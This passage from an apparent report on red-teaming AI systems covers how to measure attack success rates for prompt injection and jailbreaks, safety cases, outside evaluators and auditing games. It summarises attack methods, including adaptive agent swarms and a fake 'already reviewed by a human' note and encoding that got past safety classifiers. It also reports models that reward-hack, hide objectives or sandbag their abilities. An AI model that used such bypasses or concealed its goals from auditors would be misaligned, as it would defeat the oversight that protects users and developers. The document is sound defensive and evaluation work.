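| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 2% succeeded | 96% succeeded |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% succeeded in *AutoDojo*'s static test | 71% succeeded |
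| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Missed almost no attacks | Failed in every case |

The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario.

These figures show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard it is to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the classifiers' confidence scores. Their study counts a defence as broken even if defeating it takes a day of GPU time, though such a defence might well deter an attacker who only wants a few invoices.

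The measured success rate of adaptive attacks also depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and another of the 12 defences on a small Qwen model, and found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr's group had reached success rates between 71% and 96% against the same three defences. These results don't conflict, because the models and attacks differed, but an adaptive success rate is best read as a minimum that a better attacker could exceed.

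Static tests can lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared defences on 300 harmful requests, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacker allowed ten attempts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fixed prompts succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against a simple reminder to behave safely. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 31.3% and 16.3%, so attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against spotlighting, which had looked slightly better in the fixed test.

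Most of the increase in successful attacks seems to come from giving the attacker more tries. The strongest defence on a Qwen model combined a hardened prompt with a check on the reply. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat this defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. Even a crude test that allowed retries without showing the attacker the replies would therefore have revealed most of the problem. All eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on consumer hardware that many developers can afford.

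### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 would have a 99% chance.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Anthropic model on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan:

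| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose an average success rate of 0.05% comes entirely from one target in 100, where each attempt works 5% of the time, and the other 99 are immune. After 1,000 attempts on every target, the attacker will have broken 1% of them, while the formula predicts 39%. For a given average, any variation between targets lowers the share that the attacker eventually breaks. However, an attacker who can choose the target is still almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts on the weak one.

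Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can learn, because it can reuse a weakness it has found. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for injections in 100 scenarios. A typical goal was to make an assistant record somebody's blood pressure instead of booking a tutoring session. The agents broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries each when they started without any known strategies and kept none from one scenario to the next. They broke 95% when they saved the strategies that worked.

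Because these effects push in opposite directions, a developer can't work out the risk from many attempts by putting a one-attempt success rate into the formula. Directly measuring success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is safer.

### What it means to find nothing

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

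$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 3,000 trial attacks fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 0.1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. But an attacker who succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, so 3,000 failed attacks can't rule out a serious problem.

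The bound is even weaker when the trials resemble one another. If the 3,000 trials are 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings of an idea almost always succeed or fail together, the test is worth about 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which is an unusually large number for a clean result. The attacker built new attacks from earlier ones, so the attacks weren't independent, as they would need to be to put an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate. A better reason for confidence is that the filter didn't rely on the model to protect itself.

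The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. (In a further analysis, Argon resisted one of these attackers in 99.1% of scenarios.) A result of 0 out of 100 gives an upper bound of 3%. But when Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13% of the same scenarios within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget of 320. The bound was correct for the weaker attackers but did not predict the stronger attacker's success rate. Google had switched off its separate safeguards for these tests and most of the attackers' goals were harmless, so the 34% doesn't measure the risk to people who use Gemini.

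Sometimes an attack fails because its optimization never gets started. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection with an attacker that learns from partial success, but the attacker received no signal to learn from. The paper does not count this result in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth. Suppose the attacker succeeds with probability $q_1$ per trial against a weak system and $q_0$ against a sound one. After $n$ independent failures, the odds that the system is weak are multiplied by

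$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose each of 520 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time against a weak system and 0.05% of the time against a sound one. If all 520 fail, the odds that the system is weak fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take about 4,600 failed prompts. If an attacker beats weak systems 90% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time, a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth. If an attacker succeeds equally often against both, its failures don't help distinguish them, however strong the attacker is.

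These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to know, but a developer can roughly estimate $q_1$ by running the attacker against a copy of the email assistant with its defences removed.

### Which number to report

One red-teaming campaign can produce very different figures. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a competition in which people attacked 50 AI agents. It reports an attack success rate of 100%, but also one policy violation every 25 chats, a rate of 4%. The figures are compatible if 100% is the share of agents that somebody broke and 4% is the rate of violations per chat.

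| Measure | Most useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Judging the risk from casual attackers | Persistence |
| Share of targets ever broken | Seeing how widespread a weakness is | How much effort each break took |
| Attempts or cost to the first break | Judging whether an attack is worthwhile | How easily the attacker can repeat it |
| Severity | Deciding what to fix first | How often it happens |
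| Usefulness kept | Detecting a defence that refuses too much | Resistance to attack |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes current results and states what each one measures. In early December 2026, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt on requests for help with chemical weapons, and 2.9% for biological weapons. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures cover jailbreaks by the user in single messages and longer conversations, so the developer of an email assistant can't use them to estimate how often a hidden instruction will work. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% score for reward hacking is the share of ordinary tasks on which the agent cheated, so comparing it with the 1.4% makes no sense.

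The break rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per participant. One set of the tracker's totals, which Gray Swan doesn't link to a particular competition, lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million user messages, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, achieved at least one break. The per-message rate is more relevant to a developer who expects strangers to send one message and give up, and the per-participant rate to a developer who expects people to keep trying.

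To compare how robust models are, we need to know how often or how easily they break, because counting how many have been broken at all soon stops being informative. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a prompt-injection competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model.

The cost of an attack is often the most practical measure, because a developer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliably jailbroken. For models that resist, the cost should be reported as more than the amount spent, since a larger budget might succeed.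 Anthropic's measure for Anvil, the number of requests until half the sessions leaked, is more stable than the cost of the first successful attack.

Severity needs its own figure because an average can hide the worst case. Ten attacks that each reveal a supplier's name may matter less than one that forwards the whole mailbox. Usefulness also needs its own figure. The combined defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

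Some indexes, such as the one in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measure how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Combining both in a single score is convenient for choosing between products, but a cautious model and a permissive one could earn the same score, so a developer should also publish separate results for each type of request.

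### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately.

They found that a well-known comparison of jailbreaks plainly violated the first condition. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other, GCG, 31%. But the first method generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 100 tries, even an attacker with no skill has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

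The researchers then sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The five-point gap means little because the two studies didn't use identical judges. Still, a new attack should at least succeed more often than repeating the unaltered request.

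The second condition fails if the requests aren't really harmful. Of ten requests about political activities in the same set, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. It also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

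$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two assistants. For the first assistant, the judge counts a fraction $t = 0.76$ of successful attacks and $f = 0.16$ of failed attacks as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. For the second, $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so checking only its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make the first assistant look more robust.

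Attack success rates from different papers are rarely enough to rank systems. A comparison is much more reliable when the same team tests both systems with the same requests and number of attempts, and checks the judge's accuracy separately on each system.

### A test without a disputed judge

Many of these difficulties don't arise in the board game Go. The winner is clear from the rules, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than people. Even so, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo then failed to protect, a danger that amateurs can easily learn to see.

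Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove this weakness. KataGo's developer had already trained it on positions from the attack, and the improved version never lost to the original adversary. The researchers also ran nine rounds of their own, in which an adversary and the program took turns improving. They then trained new adversaries against frozen copies of the defended programs:

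| Defence | New adversary | Games the adversary won | Adversary's computing cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | Variant of the old attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on known attack positions | Different kind of attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Variant of the old attack | 81% | Under 5% |

After nine rounds of adversarial training, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. A developer who tested it only against those adversaries would have wrongly reported that it was robust. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't solve the problem either, as a new adversary beat that version in 78% of games.

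The win rates depend on how much the program searches before each move. The 81% win rate in the last row fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. More search didn't always help this much. Another adversary still won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo that searched 128 times as much as the program in the 81% result.

The computing figures also need careful interpretation because they include all the computing used to train the Go program, most of which went into playing well in general. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Blocking a known attack took little computing, but the protection barely extended to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

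The Go adversaries could train without limit against a fixed program and query its network directly. An attacker facing a monitored email assistant would have a harder time. On the other hand, Go should have been one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, and there are far more ways to word an email than to make a move in Go.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more from scale?

More computing power could help both attackers and defenders. In 2025, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues studied language models that varied in size by a factor of about 1,000. Without further training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples. But when the defender doubled the computing used for it, the attacker could restore its success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so it might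 eventually reverse. Many of the experiments used small models on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam, so extending the trend to today's agents is risky.

Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found in the same year that giving reasoning models more time to think, without adversarial training, made many attacks fail more often, with some success rates approaching zero. There were important exceptions, and more thinking time is unlikely to help when it is unclear whether the model should answer at all.

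The DeepMind experiments give more recent evidence. The table shows the share of scenarios that each attacker broke within 150 queries:

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

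When each of the four Gemini models attacks a copy of itself, the success rate falls from 83% for the oldest to 13% for the newest, with a small rise along the way. Defence therefore improved more than attack. Greater capability may not be the cause, because Google may also have changed how it trained the models to resist injections. Every Gemini attacker broke at least 91% of scenarios against three capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

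The most important comparison for a developer is between an existing defender and a newer attacker. As the defender, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 27% of scenarios when the attacker was also Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A robustness claim therefore needs to state when the system was tested and include a plan for retesting it.

### A minimum reporting list

A developer who claims that a system is robust should report at least the following:

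1. **System and date.** Name the exact version and say which safeguards were on.
2. **Threat model.** State what the attacker could see and change, and what counted as success.
3. **Attacker.** Say who or what attacked, whether it adapted to this defence, whether the system had trained against it, and how often it beat an undefended copy.
4. **Budget.** Give the number of targets, the attempts allowed on each, the total cost, and whether the attacker could reuse what it learned.
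5. **Success rates.** Report the share of targets broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the uncertainty. If nothing succeeded, give the upper bound and explain how independent the trials were.
6. **Effort and severity.** Give the typical cost of a break and describe the worst one. List targets that held as "more than" the budget.
7. **Judge.** Report its error rates separately for each system and type of attack.
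8. **Usefulness.** Show performance on ordinary tasks and on legitimate requests that look suspicious, before and after the defence.
9. **Gaps.** List the kinds of attack that nobody tried, and any runs left out of the results.

For the email assistant, the central claim might read: "In December 2026, an adaptive attacker that was not used in training made up to 100 attempts on each of 300 test mailboxes. It obtained an invoice from six of them (2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%), and from 240 when we removed the defences. The assistant completed 94% of ordinary tasks with the defences on and 96% without them."

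## Using red-team evidence in oversight decisions

A developer can't decide whether to release the email assistant from a test result alone. Six broken mailboxes out of 300 might be acceptable for a florist but not for a bank. The developer can explain how the result bears on the decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can then point to the step they reject.

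### A safety case for the email assistant

The developer should choose the pass mark before the tests start, since it is tempting afterwards to choose one that the assistant meets. Suppose the developer expects persistent attacks on about 50 customers a year and won't accept more than two or three leaks among them. That puts the limit at about 5%. With the results from the end of the previous section, the case might read:

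1. **Claim.** This version of the assistant, with its current safeguards on, is safe enough for small firms' routine correspondence. A persistent stranger will get an invoice out of fewer than 5% of the mailboxes he attacks.
2. **Threat model.** The stranger can send emails and read the replies to his own address. He makes up to 100 attempts on a mailbox. He can't change the user's requests, her calendar or anyone else's mail.
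3. **Evidence.** An adaptive attacker that played no part in training broke 6 of 300 test mailboxes (2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%). It broke 240 with the defences off, so it was a competent attacker.
4. **Assumption.** The testers were at least as able as the people who will attack the assistant in use.
5. **Conditions for reopening the case.** The developer reviews the case if a stranger obtains an invoice in live use, if anyone reports a severe new attack, if the model, its tools or its customers change, or if a stronger attacking model becomes available. Otherwise the case expires after six months.

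The assumption about the testers is the easiest part to get wrong. At the central estimate of 2%, the claim holds only if real attackers are no more than two and a half times as successful as the testers. At the top of the interval, they can be only a quarter more successful. In the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker multiplied the success rate against one defender by 2.4. A single new attacker model could therefore be enough to make the claim fail.

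To check the assumption, the developer can hire outside specialists to attack 100 of the mailboxes that the testers failed to break into. If the specialists break into four, the combined rate is already about 6%, and the claim is probably false. The developer should also compare attacks in live mail with the testers' list. A successful method missing from that list is a reason to doubt the testers, even if the harm was limited to one invoice.

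If a case fails, the developer could still release a version that can't send attachments and make a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

### Grading a new finding

Suppose a tester reports, a month after release, that a calendar note makes the assistant copy the user's mail to an outsider. Whether this reopens the case depends on its severity, so the developer needs a scale for rating it. In 2026 Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. In late November it still called the proposal an early draft, so the details may change.

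The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
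- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but never lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would give an attacker no added capability today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

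For the email assistant, the first axis needs replacing, since the thief is after the invoices and learns no new skill. A better measure is what the user stands to lose. With illustrative scores from 0 to 4 on each axis, two findings might compare like this:

| | Fake IT notice | Calendar note |
|---|---|---|
| What the user could lose | One invoice: 1 | All her future mail: 4 |
| How many mailboxes it works on | Most: 4 | A few: 1 |
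| How easy it is to use | Copy and paste: 4 | Weeks of adjustment: 1 |
| How easy it is to find | Already public: 4 | Known only to the tester: 0 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

The fake notice deserves the faster fix because anyone can use it today. But a total of 6 understates how serious the calendar note is, since it would be disastrous for the few people it worked on. When scores are added up, three low ones can hide a high one, which is a good reason to let reviewers raise the level.

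The developer should also set rules in advance for how to respond to findings at each severity level. After a severe finding, it might switch off the affected feature the same day and reopen the safety case, while a minor one waits for the next release. Without these rules, the people who want to launch will have to argue about the finding and the response to it at the same time.

### A real safety case and its weak points

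Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has the same parts as the case for the email assistant. Anthropic's policy calls for Level 3 protections when the company can't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those protections must make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly.

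Its threat model is a person who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who would therefore want a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's skill largely intact. The main evidence came from the public challenge described earlier, in which four people got answers to all eight questions. Each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

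However, participants in that challenge attacked earlier classifiers trained on chemical weapons, whereas the ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation and tried to address it by replaying attacks from an early bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, and an older, heavily tested system blocked 93.1%. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, this test provides little evidence of how well the new classifiers would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

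Anthropic concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That fraction is roughly the time it takes to notice and fix a jailbreak divided by the average time between new ones. If noticing and fixing a jailbreak takes five days, new ones can appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days on average. Anthropic had some evidence about the speed of fixes. It could build a new classifier in under an hour and test it in one or two more, although deployment could take days. It was much harder to know before release how often new jailbreaks would appear.

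Even limiting jailbreak availability to the lower figure protects people only if an attacker needs help for a long time. If a jailbreak is available one day in ten, someone who can get a complete plan in one day would have about six chances in two months. Anthropic recognised this possibility but provisionally left it out of the main analysis because it thought sustained help would be much more useful for such a long project.

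Conditions for reopening the case include a difference in how the safeguards perform across products and evidence that universal jailbreaks sell for more than the company's bounty pays. The top bounty is $26,000, or $520 an hour for a tester who needs 50 hours. If a black market pays more, the absence of bounty reports no longer suggests that the classifiers are working. After a change that could materially weaken the argument, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

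### The configuration nobody tested

The differences between products mattered most. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biology classifiers off for its contractors from May 2025, the month of the Level 3 report, until April 2026. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking systems with the classifiers on, and none of that work applied to a system with them off.

An inventory of safeguards is useful only for the places someone thinks to list. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep an inventory of where its safeguards were running. But according to The Next Web, it now admits that its February 2026 risk report did not consider the platforms that collect human feedback as a source of risk.

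Anthropic had no record of flagged exchanges, so it had to search the raw transcripts afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. Only 30 of the 378 were checked, and although all 30 were clean, that is compatible with about 35 bad ones among the rest. Those transcripts deserved a fuller check because the red-teamers could have included someone dangerous. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, and it has raised its February risk verdict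 from "very low" to "low".

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of testing one model at release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The classifier gap is a good argument for company-wide assessment, because even a perfect test of each new model with its safeguards on would not have revealed the gap.

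A developer of an email assistant can check that its filter and log cover every route by which mail reaches the model. The operations team uses network records, rather than memory, to list the routes, including the phone app, the free trial and the support staff's debugging tool. Every day, a program sends a harmless imitation attack through each route and raises an alarm if the filter misses it or the log doesn't record it.

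### What outside testers add

Outside testers may notice problems that employees have learned to overlook. The American and British government institutes found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past Anthropic's early classifiers. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

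The institutes had unusually good testing conditions, under an arrangement that was entirely voluntary. Anthropic gave them an unprotected version of the model, so they could develop an attack there before trying it against the safeguards. They had internal documents on known weaknesses and spoke with the company daily at critical times. The work continued over many versions, before and after release. Anthropic says this sustained contact uncovered more complex flaws than a single evaluation would have.

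Preparing for an outside review can reveal gaps in a developer's own investigation before the review begins. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which staff noticed only while assembling material for METR.

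An outside reviewer can also accept a developer's conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims, including one that its list of threats is sufficient, to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

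This disagreement matters for decisions because good safeguards and alignment might also make a more capable successor safe, whereas the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous stops holding as capabilities improve. A decision-maker who accepts METR's reasoning should therefore reassess safety after every substantial gain in capability, even if nothing has gone wrong.

METR reached this view from the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The terms changed in mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into those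 categories.

The first results of the new arrangement show that it can limit the evidence evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

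Deeper access gives evaluators more secrets to protect, so a better-informed review may be harder for the public to check. Readers then depend on the evaluators' competence and independence. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they review. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that tests must be repeatable and that an evaluator who looks only at the model may miss the effect of the software around it. For the email assistant, that software includes the mail server's rules, which may prevent more leaks than the model does.

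A small developer can offer outside testers reasonable terms without giving them an office. It provides the full assistant connected to an invented mailbox, a copy with the defences turned off, and the list of known weaknesses. The testers get several weeks, and a second round after the fixes. The contract sets the fee in advance, regardless of what they find, and lets them publish after a set period, with redactions only for unfixed flaws.

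### Testing the people who do the testing

An outside team may still miss a serious fault, and a clean report won't show that it has. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can score the auditors.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, and all three could study the model's weights and training data. Like most outside testers, the fourth team could only converse with the model. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, but the result supports asking for it.

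Later games have been less encouraging. Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing, and the agents found some planted faults but missed many. In another game, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to hide their abilities and asked an auditing team to pick them out. The team couldn't do so reliably. A little further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the models that weren't hiding anything, which made it look as if they had been.

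A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so these games give only a rough estimate of how well an audit works, though that is better than none. For the email assistant, an engineer could prepare ten copies with a fault, such as forwarding mail whenever a certain supplier's name appears, and mix them with several sound copies. The sound copies are necessary because an auditor who always reports a fault would otherwise get a perfect score. If the auditors find six of the ten faulty copies, then even with no false alarms, a clean audit of the real assistant should reduce a 10% suspicion of such a fault only to about 4%.

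### What the law asks

The clearest legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These companies must evaluate the model, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

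Article 55 doesn't set a pass mark or specify how strong the attacker must be. The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories agree to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance. Their testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The email assistant's safety case depends on the assumption that its testers did this. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable people.

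When a developer builds an email assistant on another company's model, the duty under Article 55 usually falls on the model's provider, not the developer. But the provider has no reason to test that particular mailbox, so the developer can't treat the provider's compliance as evidence about the assistant. Similarly, tests of Anthropic's classifiers were no evidence about the platforms where the classifiers were off.

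As of early December 2026, no US federal statute required developers to red-team general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January, requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

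Much federal oversight depends on companies' promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It has also promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. Members of Congress have had to seek information by letter. After Anthropic replied to questions about its models' break-ins, Rep. Casar's office listed several questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three disclosed cases were the only ones and how close a model had come to obtaining funds.

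### Red-teaming as reassurance

Companies can meet many of these requirements and promises with an exercise that changes nothing. Michael Feffer and colleagues made this criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They compared published exercises and found that "red-teaming" covered activities with different purposes, targets, settings and consequences for the product. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model while revealing little about what it had done. They think the practice can be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

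Companies now commit in advance to thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. These commitments help only if the thresholds stay fixed. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic rewrote its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

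A company may have good reasons to replace a vague threshold, but if it does so as its models approach that threshold, it loses much of the credibility it was supposed to gain by setting the threshold in advance. It could keep more of that credibility by reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a year, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the change.

Companies also publish failures that nobody forced them to reveal, which suggests that their reports aren't meant only to reassure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes being sceptical of Anthropic's reports at first but coming to value them because they disclose alarming facts that the company could have withheld. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst ones.

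The August report gives some reason to worry about this. Anthropic used a Claude model with access to internal messages and code to review the draft. The model wrote that the section it reviewed was largely faithful, but that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting in full one of the most informative incidents about how well the company's models were aligned. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but released the report without fully addressing them. A review by the company's own model does not replace an independent one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the reports, but had not done so by mid-August.

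The best test of whether red-teaming is just for show is probably whether its findings change decisions. The developer of the email assistant could publish how many findings led it to delay a release, remove a feature or reopen the safety case. If two years of red-teaming have changed no decision, either the assistant was remarkably robust from the start or the findings had no influence. Planting a serious flaw in a release candidate, without telling the people who approve releases, would help show which explanation is right.
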